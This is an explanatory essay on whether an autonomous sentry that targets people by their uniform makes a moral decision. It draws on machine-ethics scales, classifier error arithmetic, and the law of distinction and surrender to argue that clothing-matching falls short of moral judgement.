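# Can a Robot That Selects Targets by Clothing or Appearance Make a Moral Decision?

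## What does it mean to ask whether a robot makes a moral decision?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Engineers can give it a description of the people to attack, such as the colour and pattern of an army's uniform, and leave it to fire on anyone who matches. Whether such a weapon makes a moral decision or only sorts people into classes is a question in moral philosophy. The answer bears on who should be held responsible for the deaths and which tasks armies may hand to machines.

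Suppose a human guard and an armed robot, the sentry, watch the same stretch of border in wartime from separate posts. The guard has orders to fire on enemy soldiers, and the sentry fires on anyone it classifies as wearing an enemy uniform. An enemy soldier with a rifle advances within range of both, and both fire. The result is the same whichever bullet arrives first. What, if anything, did the guard do that the sentry did not?

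### The weapon and the law

Governments have been working on a legal definition that would cover the sentry. *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft that the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems had reached by December 2025, includes any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a human set the target's parameters beforehand, as a human did for the sentry. The group went on revising its text in 2026. In a UN transcript of that year's session, the chair explained that under the later wording a system still qualifies when people specify only a class of targets and the system picks which members of the class to engage. "Anyone in enemy uniform" is such a class. Neither version is treaty law. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty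 mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia kept a November conference from agreeing a mandate for a treaty.

The United States has had its own definition of an autonomous weapon system since 2012. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) quote it in full in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. It includes weapons that a human supervisor could override, so the sentry would still count as one even if an officer could switch it off. They also describe what is new about such weapons. For centuries a soldier aimed at a particular target before firing, as the guard did. Now people specify the target abstractly, by a rule, before anyone has appeared, as the sentry's makers did when they described a kind of man.

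The shot was lawful on the facts given. The law of war's rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so the guard may fire on the advancing rifleman but not on the farmer ploughing behind him. Attackers must also spare anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through capture, surrender or incapacity. A soldier who throws down his rifle and raises his hands is hors de combat, though his clothes have not changed. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross found it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. It proposed a ban, which would cover the sentry, on any autonomous weapon whose target profile (the stored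 description of sensor readings that triggers an attack) represents people.

### Three senses of "decide"

Much of the disagreement over the sentry comes from the verb "decide", which people use for at least three different things.

In the weakest sense, to decide is to produce one output where several were possible. A thermostat decides in this sense whether to turn on the furnace, and a robot sentry decides whether to fire. The sentry's classifier, the program that assigns an image of a person to a class, returns a score for each figure in view, and the gun fires or not depending on whether the score passes a threshold. Nobody at the border chooses that outcome for that person. *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (Allen, 2010) gives automatic border sentries as an example of machines "selecting among options that have moral consequences" without direct human oversight. Allen, a philosopher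 of mind and science, left open whether this was "really" decision making and was concerned with whether engineers could make such machines sophisticated enough to weigh the factors that matter.

People usually take a moral decision to involve more than selecting a target. Someone who decides for a reason chooses an act because something counts in favour of it, and normally drops the act if that consideration no longer holds. The human guard fires because the man is coming at the post with a rifle. If the rifle turns out to be a crutch, the guard no longer has that reason and lowers the weapon. The robot sentry fires because the score passed the threshold, but it is open to dispute whether this was its reason for firing or only the cause.

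One easy way to credit the sentry with reasons is to predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, borrowed this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Computer users do this constantly, as when they explain a spelling correction by what the word processor "believes". In the same way, one can say that the sentry fires because it believes the figure is an enemy. But the approach applies equally to the word processor, and Moor allowed that one can take this stance purely as a convenience. It gives people a workable way to talk about the sentry but doesn't settle the dispute about its reasons.

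Reasons need not be moral ones, either, as when a burglar picks the back window because a street lamp lights the front. To decide morally is to ask, however briefly, whether an act is permissible and to take the answer into account. The guard who hesitates because the soldier looks about fourteen has asked that question. Answering it takes moral judgement, which means working out what ought to be done in a particular case by weighing the considerations that bear on it. A decision can be moral in this sense and still be wicked, as when a guard shoots a prisoner he knows is helpless.

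The sentry selects targets, and the argument is over whether it does anything more. A tired, well-drilled human guard may also do no more than select, firing at a patch of enemy cloth as automatically as the sentry does. Allen pointed out that there is never time to compute all the consequences of an act, so moral agents have to rely on dispositions to react acceptably, then reconsider their reactions afterward, hoping to respond better next time. If that is right, the comparison has to rest on what the guard is capable of, including going over the shot that night and concluding that it was wrong, rather than on what the guard thought in the half-second before firing.

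### Moral consequences without a moral decision

A selection can have serious moral consequences even if moral considerations played no part in it. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* opens with a train that will kill five workers unless someone switches it to a branch line, where it will kill one. Driverless trains already ran in several cities, and Wallach thought it not unlikely that a computer would some day face a similar choice. Suppose the computer at the switch has only the timetable. People will live or die by its output, but the number of workers on each track will not have affected it. Similarly, if the sentry fires and a man dies, its output has moral consequences, but his death is not evidence of how the sentry arrived at that output.

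Wallach was introducing machine ethics, the study of whether and how engineers can make machines behave ethically. The field grew from the practical worry, as Allen put it, that most machines making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account. Designers of a simple machine can foresee every situation it will meet and program a response to each, but a machine that meets unforeseen situations needs some way to evaluate its options. Wallach did not require this method to simulate human moral decision-making, so machine ethics could succeed in producing robots that reliably behave well without settling whether any of them had made a moral decision.

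### Placing the sentry on two scales

Assessing machines requires two more terms. A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong and that can act in the light of moral reasons. An adult who finds a stranger's wallet is a moral agent, unlike a river that floods a village. An agent is morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise or blame the agent for it. A guard who shoots a prisoner is to blame for the death, but normally not if the rifle went off because of a hidden fault. Philosophers have long disputed what an agent must be like to be responsible, but causing a death is clearly not enough, since the faulty rifle also caused one.

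*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, sets out the best-known scale of ethical agency. Ethical-impact agents are things whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cockpit alarm that warns a pilot that the plane is too close to the ground, or a cash machine that pays out the right sum. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor described them as acting *from* ethics, not merely according to it. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, can also make these judgements, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about things) as well.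 One machine can belong to several kinds at once.

The sentry is an ethical-impact agent. Whether it is also an implicit ethical agent is harder to settle, because that depends on what people put into it and why. Its rule spares people in ordinary clothes. If the designers chose the rule to protect those people, the machine contains a crude version of distinction, much as the cash machine contains a crude version of honesty. If they chose it to save ammunition, the code would be identical but the ethical consideration would be missing. Moor also recognised implicit *unethical* agents, such as a home computer that a virus has turned into a source of spam. The sentry would be one of these if it were loaded with a description of some ethnic group's traditional dress, even if its matching software were unchanged.

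The sentry is not an explicit ethical agent. It registers only appearance and follows a single rule, so it has no conflict between rules to resolve. Designers could add detectors for raised hands, stretchers and children. Moor conceded in 2007 that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, so there may be no exact point where enough detectors add up to an explicit agent. On Moor's description, though, an explicit agent would be able to handle conflicting cues, such as raised hands with a grenade in one of them, without a response written in advance. The sentry as described is nowhere near that. In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) keeps Moor's scale as a baseline and places most current applications, including self-driving vehicles, in the implicit class.

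The sentry is not a full ethical agent either, but Moor doubted that this mattered much for robot ethics. A chess computer has no consciousness or free will, yet it plays excellent chess because it receives the right information and processes it well. The comparison is persuasive if only the quality of the move matters, since a good chess move is good whoever makes it. But the case of the guard and the sentry raises the question of whether a killing's justification depends partly on the killer's reasons, and the chess comparison cannot answer that.

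Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all. For the sentry, this disagreement is partly about words, since even a wristwatch can be an ethical-impact agent, and a wristwatch is plainly not a moral agent as defined above. The choice of word may still influence people. Allen took seriously the complaint that calling machines "agents" helps people avoid responsibility for their own technology, but guessed that the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" might instead make users more wary.

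In their book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen graded machines on two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is what the machine has the power to do on its own. Ethical sensitivity, as Yale Scientific explains in reporting Wallach's account, is the inputs the machine can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little autonomy and is sensitive only to temperature. Machines low on both dimensions have operational morality, which means that their designers and programmers have largely settled what counts as acceptable behaviour. Machines further up have functional morality, which means that they have some capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and select among their options accordingly. Allen added that the distinctions are not strict and that functional morality may fall well short of full human moral agency.

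On this scheme, the sentry has a great deal of autonomy, because it can kill unsupervised, but it is sensitive only to clothing. It has operational morality at most, and even that depends on where it is placed. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* ties operational morality to the designers' ability to predict every situation the machine will encounter. They might be able to do so for a fenced and mined strip that only an attacker would enter. They could not do so for a village street, where soldiers surrender and boys wear army jackets, so the sentry would need functional morality there, which it lacks.

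### Two meanings of "autonomy"

"Autonomous" can mean operating unsupervised, which is all that the UN and American definitions of an autonomous weapon require, or self-governing, which is what philosophers mean when they call a person autonomous. Calling a weapon autonomous in the first sense therefore doesn't show that it decides for itself. Jonathan Dancy, a moral philosopher, made this distinction in a comment on Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), where he wrote that machines may act independently, "which is not the same as autonomously".

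*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) bases its argument on the difference between acting autonomously and having autonomy. Having autonomy, on Bellaby's account, includes the capacity to reflect critically on one's aims and reject them. Simple sentry guns that fire when somebody crosses a line do not even act autonomously. Bellaby calls them automatic, because nothing between stimulus and response evaluates whether to shoot. A sentry that selects targets by clothing has a classifier between the two, but the classifier evaluates what the figure looks like, not whether to shoot it. If its operators replace the enemy's uniform with their own army's in the stored description, it will fire on their own army just as dependably.

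A defender of the sentry may argue that soldiers are no freer, since they too receive their targets from above and are trained to comply. Bellaby replies that soldiers can always refuse an order, and that others expect them to refuse an unjustified one. Conditioning limits soldiers, but it isn't part of what they are in the way a program is part of a machine. This argument holds against the sentry, which cannot refuse anything, but it is weaker as a claim about every possible machine. Bellaby considers a machine that could examine and rewrite its own principles, which might have a claim to responsibility for what it did. But it would also be free to ignore its instructions, and Bellaby concludes that it would be too unpredictable to be of any real military use. Under the UN group's draft of December 2025, states should likewise ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission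 parameters without human intervention. A sentry built to that standard could operate unsupervised for months but could never come to reject the order to fire on a particular uniform.

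## How does a machine select people by their clothing or appearance?

A robot sentry selects people by comparing sensor readings with a target profile. A human guard ordered to fire on enemy soldiers already knows what a soldier is, but the sentry has only the profile and the readings. *Targeting People* (2019), Maya Brehm's policy note for the British organisation Article 36, describes the general pattern: sensors collect data, algorithms classify it against profiles that people encoded beforehand, and actuators apply force.

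### From sensor reading to shot

The sentry's camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A detection program searches the grid for regions shaped like a person and marks each one. This step does not distinguish soldiers from civilians. The classifier then compares each marked region with the target profile and returns a score, such as 0.93 for "enemy uniform". A person sets the threshold for firing, so the sentry would fire on that score if the threshold were 0.9 but not if it were 0.95.

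Other weapons follow a similar sequence using different measurements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals as possible triggers in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and Hellström (2012), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, calls a landmine fully autonomous, though it has a single trigger and can only explode. A mine has no step for detecting a person or a uniform, so a farmer's foot sets it off as readily as a soldier's. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that weapons like these do not require artificial intelligence. The sentry does, because clothing creases, fades and gets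 muddy, and a basic trigger is too simple to allow for those changes.

Errors can occur at every step. The army may have described an outdated uniform, fog may wash out the colours, the software may mistake a scarecrow for a person, and the bullet may hit someone standing behind the target. A human advised by a computer can reject a false identification, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that in an autonomous weapon it can lead directly to lethal action. The ICRC adds that these systems are less reliable in war than in peacetime, because opponents hack and deceive them. An enemy who learns what the sentry's profile contains can change clothes to avoid matching it.

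### What a rule and a trained classifier contain

An engineer can write the comparison by hand, for example as a rule that returns "enemy" if enough of the torso falls within a certain range of grey-green and a certain badge appears on the sleeve. Anyone who can read the program can see what counts as a uniform and can often foresee mistakes, such as missing a soldier whose badge is covered in mud or flagging a hunter in a surplus jacket that still has its badge.

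The alternative is to train a classifier. People collect many images and label each one "enemy uniform" or "other". A program adjusts a set of internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels, then applies those numbers to new images. Nobody has to write down what the uniform looks like. A trained classifier can recognize a muddy uniform if the training images included muddy soldiers, but it can also come to depend on any other difference between the two sets of images. If most of the images labeled "enemy uniform" show snow, a snowy background may make the classifier more likely to give that answer, and people may not notice the fault until the classifier is used where there is no snow.

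The written rule contains its author's description of a uniform, and the trained classifier contains a statistical summary of images that somebody sorted. Neither contains the fact that armies issue uniforms to show who belongs to them, or that a person can borrow one or take it off. A human guard knows these things, so he doesn't fire at a uniform on a washing line. The robot sentry holds its fire only if its detection program finds no body inside the uniform.

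Brehm uses the term "proxy indicators" for the contours, features and gestures that represent human beings in such a system. These proxies can introduce distinctions that nobody defends. The example in Brehm's note is the "signature strike", a drone attack on men who match a pattern associated with terrorist activity but whose identities the attackers do not know. Critics found that the categories behind these strikes weakened the protection of civilian men of military age. Humans were involved in every strike, so the targets were not selected autonomously, but a classifier trained on labels with the same bias would reproduce it.

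A trained classifier is also harder to inspect than a written rule. The ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and it thinks systems that keep learning after activation are likely to fall into that class. A written rule is less open to this objection, but it works poorly when clothing is muddy.

### The same detector in two places

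Suppose, using invented figures, that the sentry correctly flags 95% of the enemy soldiers it sees and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. It stands first beside a village where it sees 100 soldiers and 5,000 civilians, and then on a fenced strip where it sees 100 soldiers and 10 civilians.

| | Village | Fenced strip |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers present | 100 | 100 |
| Civilians present | 5,000 | 10 |
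| Soldiers flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Civilians flagged | 100 | 0.2 on average |
| Soldiers as a share of everyone flagged | 48.7% | 99.8% |
| Share of all people classified correctly | 97.9% | 95.3% |

In the village, more than half of the people the sentry fires on are civilians, even though it misidentifies only one civilian in fifty. On the strip, it would flag an average of one civilian in every five deployments of this size.

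The bottom row is a reason to distrust a single advertised accuracy figure. The sentry has a higher accuracy score in the village, even though it does far more harm there, because nearly everyone in the village is a civilian and it classifies most civilians correctly. A broken sentry that never fired would score slightly higher still, at 98.0%.

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, explains the difference. The detector is 47.5 times as likely to flag a soldier as a civilian (0.95 divided by 0.02), so a flag multiplies the odds that the figure is a soldier by 47.5. On the strip, those odds start at 10 to 1 and rise to 475 to 1. In the village, they start at 1 to 50 and rise only to 47.5 to 50, a little worse than even.

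The machine is the same in both places, but the reliability of its flags depends on who else is nearby, which the sentry cannot tell from a person's clothing. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) opposes a general ban mainly because of this dependence. Wood reads distinction as governing how weapons are used, rather than the weapons themselves. Even a primitive system may therefore be lawful in some places, and commanders have to know its limits well enough to keep it out of places where it would be unlawful.

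Brehm objects to the usual way of creating the right place, which is to clear people out and control access. Anyone who then strays in may have to show that they are not a target, although the law expects the attacker to establish that they are. The arithmetic gives this objection some support. Although the fence reduces the number of civilians at risk, each of the ten on the strip faces the same 2% chance of being wrongly flagged as each of the villagers.

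### Deriving the threshold

Engineers can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other kind. Suppose a stricter setting flags 70% of soldiers and 0.1% of civilians. In the village, the sentry would flag 70 soldiers and 5 civilians, but it would miss 30 soldiers instead of 5. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss a soldier compared with flagging a civilian.

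Let *p* be the probability that a figure is an enemy soldier, given the sensor readings and the mix of people in the area. Count the harm of letting a soldier pass as 1 and the harm of killing a civilian as *r*, and assume that the correct outcomes cost nothing. Firing does harm only if the figure is a civilian, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *r*. Holding fire does harm only if the figure is a soldier, so its expected harm is *p*. Firing is therefore the less harmful choice when

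(1 − *p*) × *r* < *p*, which rearranges to *p* > *r* / (1 + *r*).

If killing a civilian is 9 times as bad as missing a soldier, the sentry should fire only when *p* exceeds 0.9. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. For someone who thinks no number of missed soldiers could outweigh one dead civilian, *r* has no upper limit and the threshold approaches 1. No camera can provide that much certainty, so the sentry would never fire.

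The formula can also be used in reverse, to find which values would justify what a weapon does. With its original setting, the sentry in the village kills 100 civilians for every 95 soldiers. Leaving it switched on is justified only if *r* is below 0.95, meaning that killing a civilian is at least slightly less bad than letting a soldier through. On the strip, the same behaviour is justified for any *r* up to 475.

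Because 100 of the 110 people in the strip are soldiers, *p* is already 0.91 before the sentry examines anyone's clothes. At *r* = 9, a machine with no uniform detector could therefore fire at every human shape and still satisfy the formula.

All this assumes that *p* is a real probability, which a classifier's raw score may not be. Of the figures that score 0.93, the share who are soldiers could be 60% rather than 93%. That share can also change when the army moves the sentry to a place with a different mix of people.

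### Who supplies *r*?

Whether the figure is a soldier is a matter of fact, so a classifier can estimate *p* from labelled images. But images of the border are not evidence of how much worse it is to kill a farmer than to let a rifleman through. People have to make that moral judgement for the sentry, and they may do so without noticing. An engineer who leaves the threshold at its default of 0.5 has set *r* at 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

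Engineers might instead have the machine learn *r* by finding the value that best fits thousands of records of past decisions by experienced guards. The result would describe how those guards behaved, and even that description would be uncertain. A guard who shot a civilian may have cared little about civilians or may have felt sure he was looking at a soldier, and a record of the shot alone is consistent with both explanations.

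If better records showed that the guards had acted on an *r* of 2, somebody would still have to judge whether 2 was right and whether tired conscripts were the people to learn from. Surveying the public would only shift the judgement to the choice of whom to ask. Learning *r* from data would make it harder to see who had settled the value, but the sentry would still not have judged it. People also learn much of their sense of what a life is worth from others, so the source of *r* cannot be the whole difference between the guard and the sentry. Another difference is that the guard can ask whether what he learned is right, while the sentry's program has no step that does this, wherever its *r* came from.

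The ICRC holds that judging whether a person is protected takes a qualitative, contextual assessment that cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile. Wood is more open to numbers when discussing proportionality, the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage. Wood concedes that precise values are contentious but expects military lawyers to make a rough evaluation anyway. The ICRC has the better case against a fixed number, because a threshold chosen months earlier treats very different mistakes alike. Letting a deserter slip past does an army almost no harm, while letting through a man who is carrying explosives to a hospital can do a great deal.

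### What existing weapons select

No strong public evidence shows that any deployed weapon selects people by their clothing. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where civilians are absent, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception. The ICRC wants states to agree to its proposed ban before anyone develops autonomous weapons to attack people. It has an interest in describing current practice this way, because a ban is easier to win if no army has to give anything up.

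However, other sources agree with it. Hellström explains that the Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships since the 1980s, selects approaching objects by their speed and direction. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers the Bullfrog, a newer autonomous machine gun that shoots at drones. Blanchard and Bruun write that advances in AI *would* make it possible to target individual people, and they treat this as the main worry in the international debate.

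Objects are easier than people for a machine to classify, and their legal status is more stable. An enemy warship remains a military objective whatever its crew are doing, so a commander's judgement when switching the weapon on will probably still hold when it fires. A person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds. But the practice of targeting only objects may not last. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes older sensor-triggered weapons as mostly defensive and often stationary, with fixed target profiles. The ICRC now sees military interest in a broader range of targets and in offensive systems.

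The closest historical precedent for the sentry is the SGR-A1, a stationary armed robot that Samsung Techwin built for the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. Velez-Green (2015) tells its history in *The South Korean Sentry*. Development began in 2006, and the first test in the zone was reportedly in 2010. The robot had low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. It could spot a target two miles away by day and call out a warning.

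Accounts differ on whether the robot could fire without a human command. Hellström and PBS, in *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger*, describe an automatic mode, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Velez-Green concluded that outsiders could not be sure.

How the SGR-A1 identified enemies is less disputed, and it did not use clothing. Velez-Green reports that the engineers programmed it to identify any human in the zone as an enemy, since the zone was so heavily fortified that no civilians were in it. This takes the reasoning of the fenced strip to its limit. If designers are confident enough about who is present, *p* passes the threshold before the camera detects any clothing. Safety then depends on the claim that the zone contains no civilians, which a single refugee on foot would make false. Velez-Green accepted that the same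 programming would do more harm than good on the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross illegally are no military threat. South Korea's military still uses AI along the zone, but Choi (2026) describes its role there as surveillance.

### The evidence on uniforms and surrender

Wood writes, citing two works, that machines can already determine whether clothing matches an enemy uniform at least about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation. If so, the sentry is closer to practical use than one would expect from the record of deployed weapons.

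The first, by Scharre and Sayler (2016), is a policy brief on how weapons already use autonomy and how fully autonomous ones would differ. The second, *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (Winter, 2020), does hold that machines may now surpass humans at observation and recognition. Winter cites research on detecting breast and skin cancer, face recognition, a company's web pages about a scanner for hidden weapons, and a 2017 press release about a start-up that won an image-recognition contest. These sources are evidence that classifiers can sort some kinds of image very well, but none is a trial of telling one army's jacket from another's at dusk, on a man half hidden by a wall. Winter also concluded that machines' capacity for judgement was so limited that using autonomous weapons in conflict would be unlawful.

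Wood may still be right about the capability. Image recognition has improved since 2020, and matching a known camouflage pattern in good light is not an unusual task. But a commander would need the sentry's error rates for soldiers and for civilians, in the weather and at the distances where it will operate, and an estimate of how many of each are nearby. Wood's comparison with human combatants would require the same figures for them, since human guards also shoot the wrong people.

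The evidence that machines can recognise surrender is weaker. Wood's main text says that machines can reliably recognise a soldier laying down arms and raising his hands, and that some existing platforms already do so, but the endnote says only that certain South Korean systems "are claimed" to have this ability. One of the endnote's two sources, Velez-Green's essay, says that the SGR-A1 can recognise surrender motions but gives no test results. It also says that robotic sensors of the time could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants.

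Recognising surrender is difficult, and better cameras will not entirely solve the problem. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) calls it "a hard problem for robots" and discusses perception first. In an ICRC example, a soldier puts down his rifle and raises his hands, but to a machine's sensors his movements could look much like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and attack. There is also no single agreed signal for surrender. France and Belgium understand a white flag as surrender, whereas Canada and the United States understand it as a wish to negotiate.

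Wood replies that the law protects only those who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so nobody has to guess what a soldier is thinking. This reduces the problem, but a classifier trained on few images of people making a particular surrender gesture may still fail to recognize it, even when it is clear to a human guard.

The sentry detects only clothing, so an enemy soldier who surrenders still scores above the threshold. A test of how well the sentry recognises uniforms would count killing him as a correct result.

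## Does clothing show whether someone may be attacked?

The sentry's rule equates wearing the enemy's uniform with being a lawful target. The two usually coincide when regular armies fight each other, but they differ often enough that a guard who looked only at clothing would kill people whom the law protects.

### What a uniform is for

Attackers can follow the principle of distinction only if they can tell fighters from civilians. The law of war therefore requires combatants to make themselves distinguishable while they attack or prepare to attack. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that fighters who cannot do this, perhaps because they have no uniforms, must at least carry their arms openly during an engagement and, before it, while the enemy can see them.

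There is a moral as well as a practical case for soldiers wearing uniforms. A soldier in uniform accepts the risk of being a visible target, and in return civilians have some hope of safety. If soldiers disguise themselves as civilians, the enemy will start shooting civilians too. The law therefore forbids fighters to kill by posing as civilians.

A uniform is evidence of someone's status but doesn't create it. Soldiers still belong to the army when they go running in tracksuits, and putting on a uniform doesn't make an actor a soldier. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars, which it finds by their transmissions. Transmitting is part of what makes something an active hostile radar, so the Harpy detects a defining feature of its target. The SPICE-250, a guided munition with image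 recognition, is trained to identify a type of target by its appearance. Its reliability depends on how well the visual features it uses indicate the legally relevant ones.

The sentry resembles the SPICE-250, with an extra step. It uses a clothing match as a proxy for membership of the enemy army, and membership as a proxy for being a lawful target, but either inference can be wrong.

### Six hard cases

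The table applies the sentry's rule to six people. It assumes that the camera works perfectly and that the sentry identifies every garment correctly.

| Person | Does the law allow an attack? | Which fact decides? | Does clothing show it? | What the sentry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendering soldier | No | He has clearly expressed an intention to surrender and has stopped fighting | No | Fires |
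| Soldier unconscious from a wound | No | He cannot defend himself | No | Fires |
| Military medic or chaplain | No, unless they commit hostile acts | Their role in the army | Sometimes, through an armband | Fires |
| Civilian in a surplus camouflage jacket | No, unless taking a direct part in the fighting | He does not belong to the army | No, and the jacket suggests the opposite | Fires if the jacket matches |
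| Fighter in civilian clothes | Yes, while taking a direct part in the fighting | What he is doing, or his combat role in an armed group | No | Holds fire |
| Child in uniform | Usually yes | Membership of the army | Yes, though it does not show age | Fires |

With perfect vision, the sentry still kills four people whom the law protects and spares one whom it does not.

Of the people in the table, only medics and chaplains would benefit from better clothing recognition. They belong to the armed forces and wear the same uniform as the infantry, but medics usually add an armband with a red cross or red crescent. Engineers could program the sentry to hold fire when it detects one. This would not help a medic whose armband is muddy or turned away from the camera. That medic has the same legal protection, because it comes from the medical role and not from the badge. Detecting weapons would not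 solve the problem, since medics are allowed to carry light arms to defend themselves and their patients.

A robot that detected posture as well as clothing still could not always tell whether a soldier may be attacked. Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the law protects a soldier knocked unconscious in the fighting but not one asleep in his barracks, though both lie still in the same uniform. A guard who saw the first man fall could tell which he was, and a machine might also distinguish them if it kept a record of the past few minutes, but a single image of the man lying there is not enough. Looking for blood would not help either, because the legal test is whether a soldier can defend himself, and a wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target.

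When there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the law requires attackers to presume that he is. Sari argues that a machine can follow this rule by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. But the sentry's confidence score measures whether the surplus jacket matches, which doesn't settle whether the man wearing it is a civilian. The sentry could be 99% confident of the match, and be right, even though the man is a hunter who bought the jacket at a market.

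The child's case is different because the uniform does show the fact the law usually relies on, that the wearer is a combatant. International law forbids armies to recruit children under fifteen, but on the usual reading a child recruited anyway is still a combatant, so the sentry fires lawfully. The guard who hesitates because the soldier looks about fourteen is responding to something the law does not require him to consider, and few people would think worse of him for it.

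### Can a machine recognise the facts that clothing leaves out?

Wood thinks that machines can already match uniforms, which is the primary task of distinction between uniformed armies. But Wood does not claim that clothing always shows who may be attacked, and holds that machines can also recognise the main exceptions.

Surrender is the exception that critics emphasise most. Wood stresses that the law requires surrender to be clearly expressed, and argues that the recognised signals, such as raising one's hands or waggling an aircraft's wings, either take away the person's ability to fight or accompany an act that does. Dropping a rifle, for instance, both signals surrender and disarms the soldier, so a machine could look for that act without knowing anything about his state of mind. A person who shouts "I surrender" but keeps shooting is not protected.

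Sparrow thought recognising surrender would be much harder for a machine than recognising soldiers. A machine might find enemy troops by looking for a body's heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it must also tell what those people are doing, such as leaving cover or letting go of a weapon. Computer vision has improved enormously since he wrote this in 2015. He also argued that the signals of surrender vary with the circumstances, so a robot has to interpret what someone means by a movement. Better computer vision weakens this argument less than the first.

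Even a clear expression of surrender has to be understood, but the treaty protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, whether or not the attacker recognised him. An army therefore could not excuse the sentry's shot by saying that the machine detects only clothing.

For wounded soldiers, Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, under which attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The rule comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. An infantryman clearing a trench may be able to see that an enemy is helpless, and must then spare him, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot see this and is not legally required to. Similarly, what an autonomous weapon can be expected to recognise depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

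This standard is reasonable for pilots but suits the sentry badly. A pilot knows little about the men below because he is flying over them at speed. The sentry stands where a human guard could see the wounded man clearly, and it lacks the information only because its makers gave it nothing but a uniform detector. Wood accepts that a weapon's limitations do not excuse its users. A note in the same article adds that, because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, autonomous weapons will arguably need at least minimal means of recognising people who are hors de combat. Otherwise, they must be used in a way that avoids the problem, such as a single strike that gives the weapon no chance to kill the people it has just wounded. The sentry has no such means and stays switched on, so even Wood's defence of uniform matching does not cover a machine that only matches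 uniforms.

Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight" leash from those on a "long" one by how much opportunity they have to operate independently between release and impact. Targets have little chance to surrender to a missile that lands seconds after launch, but someone will probably try to surrender to a sentry weapon that stands guard for months. The ICRC warns that weapons that cannot recognise when soldiers have surrendered or are incapacitated would keep attacking them, and so may violate the rule against leaving no survivors, particularly when used in swarms or large numbers.

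### Mistakes about individuals

Wood also argues that an attack can be lawful even if the attacker expects the machine to mistake some civilians for soldiers. Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy command centre where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress with high reliability and carried weapons with medium reliability would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that if the attack is otherwise lawful, the army must normally use the drone.

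The law forbids making civilians the object of attack, but it allows some incidental deaths. One might therefore object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone selects her and shoots her. Wood answers that the commander directs either weapon at the command centre, and that a bomb cannot distinguish between people at all.

Sari's account of the law weakens this answer. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and Sari argues that this duty concerns the specific person or object they will strike, not the category it belongs to. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the vehicle on the screen is one and not a lorry. By the same reasoning, establishing that the building is a lawful target would not establish that the woman with the mop is one.

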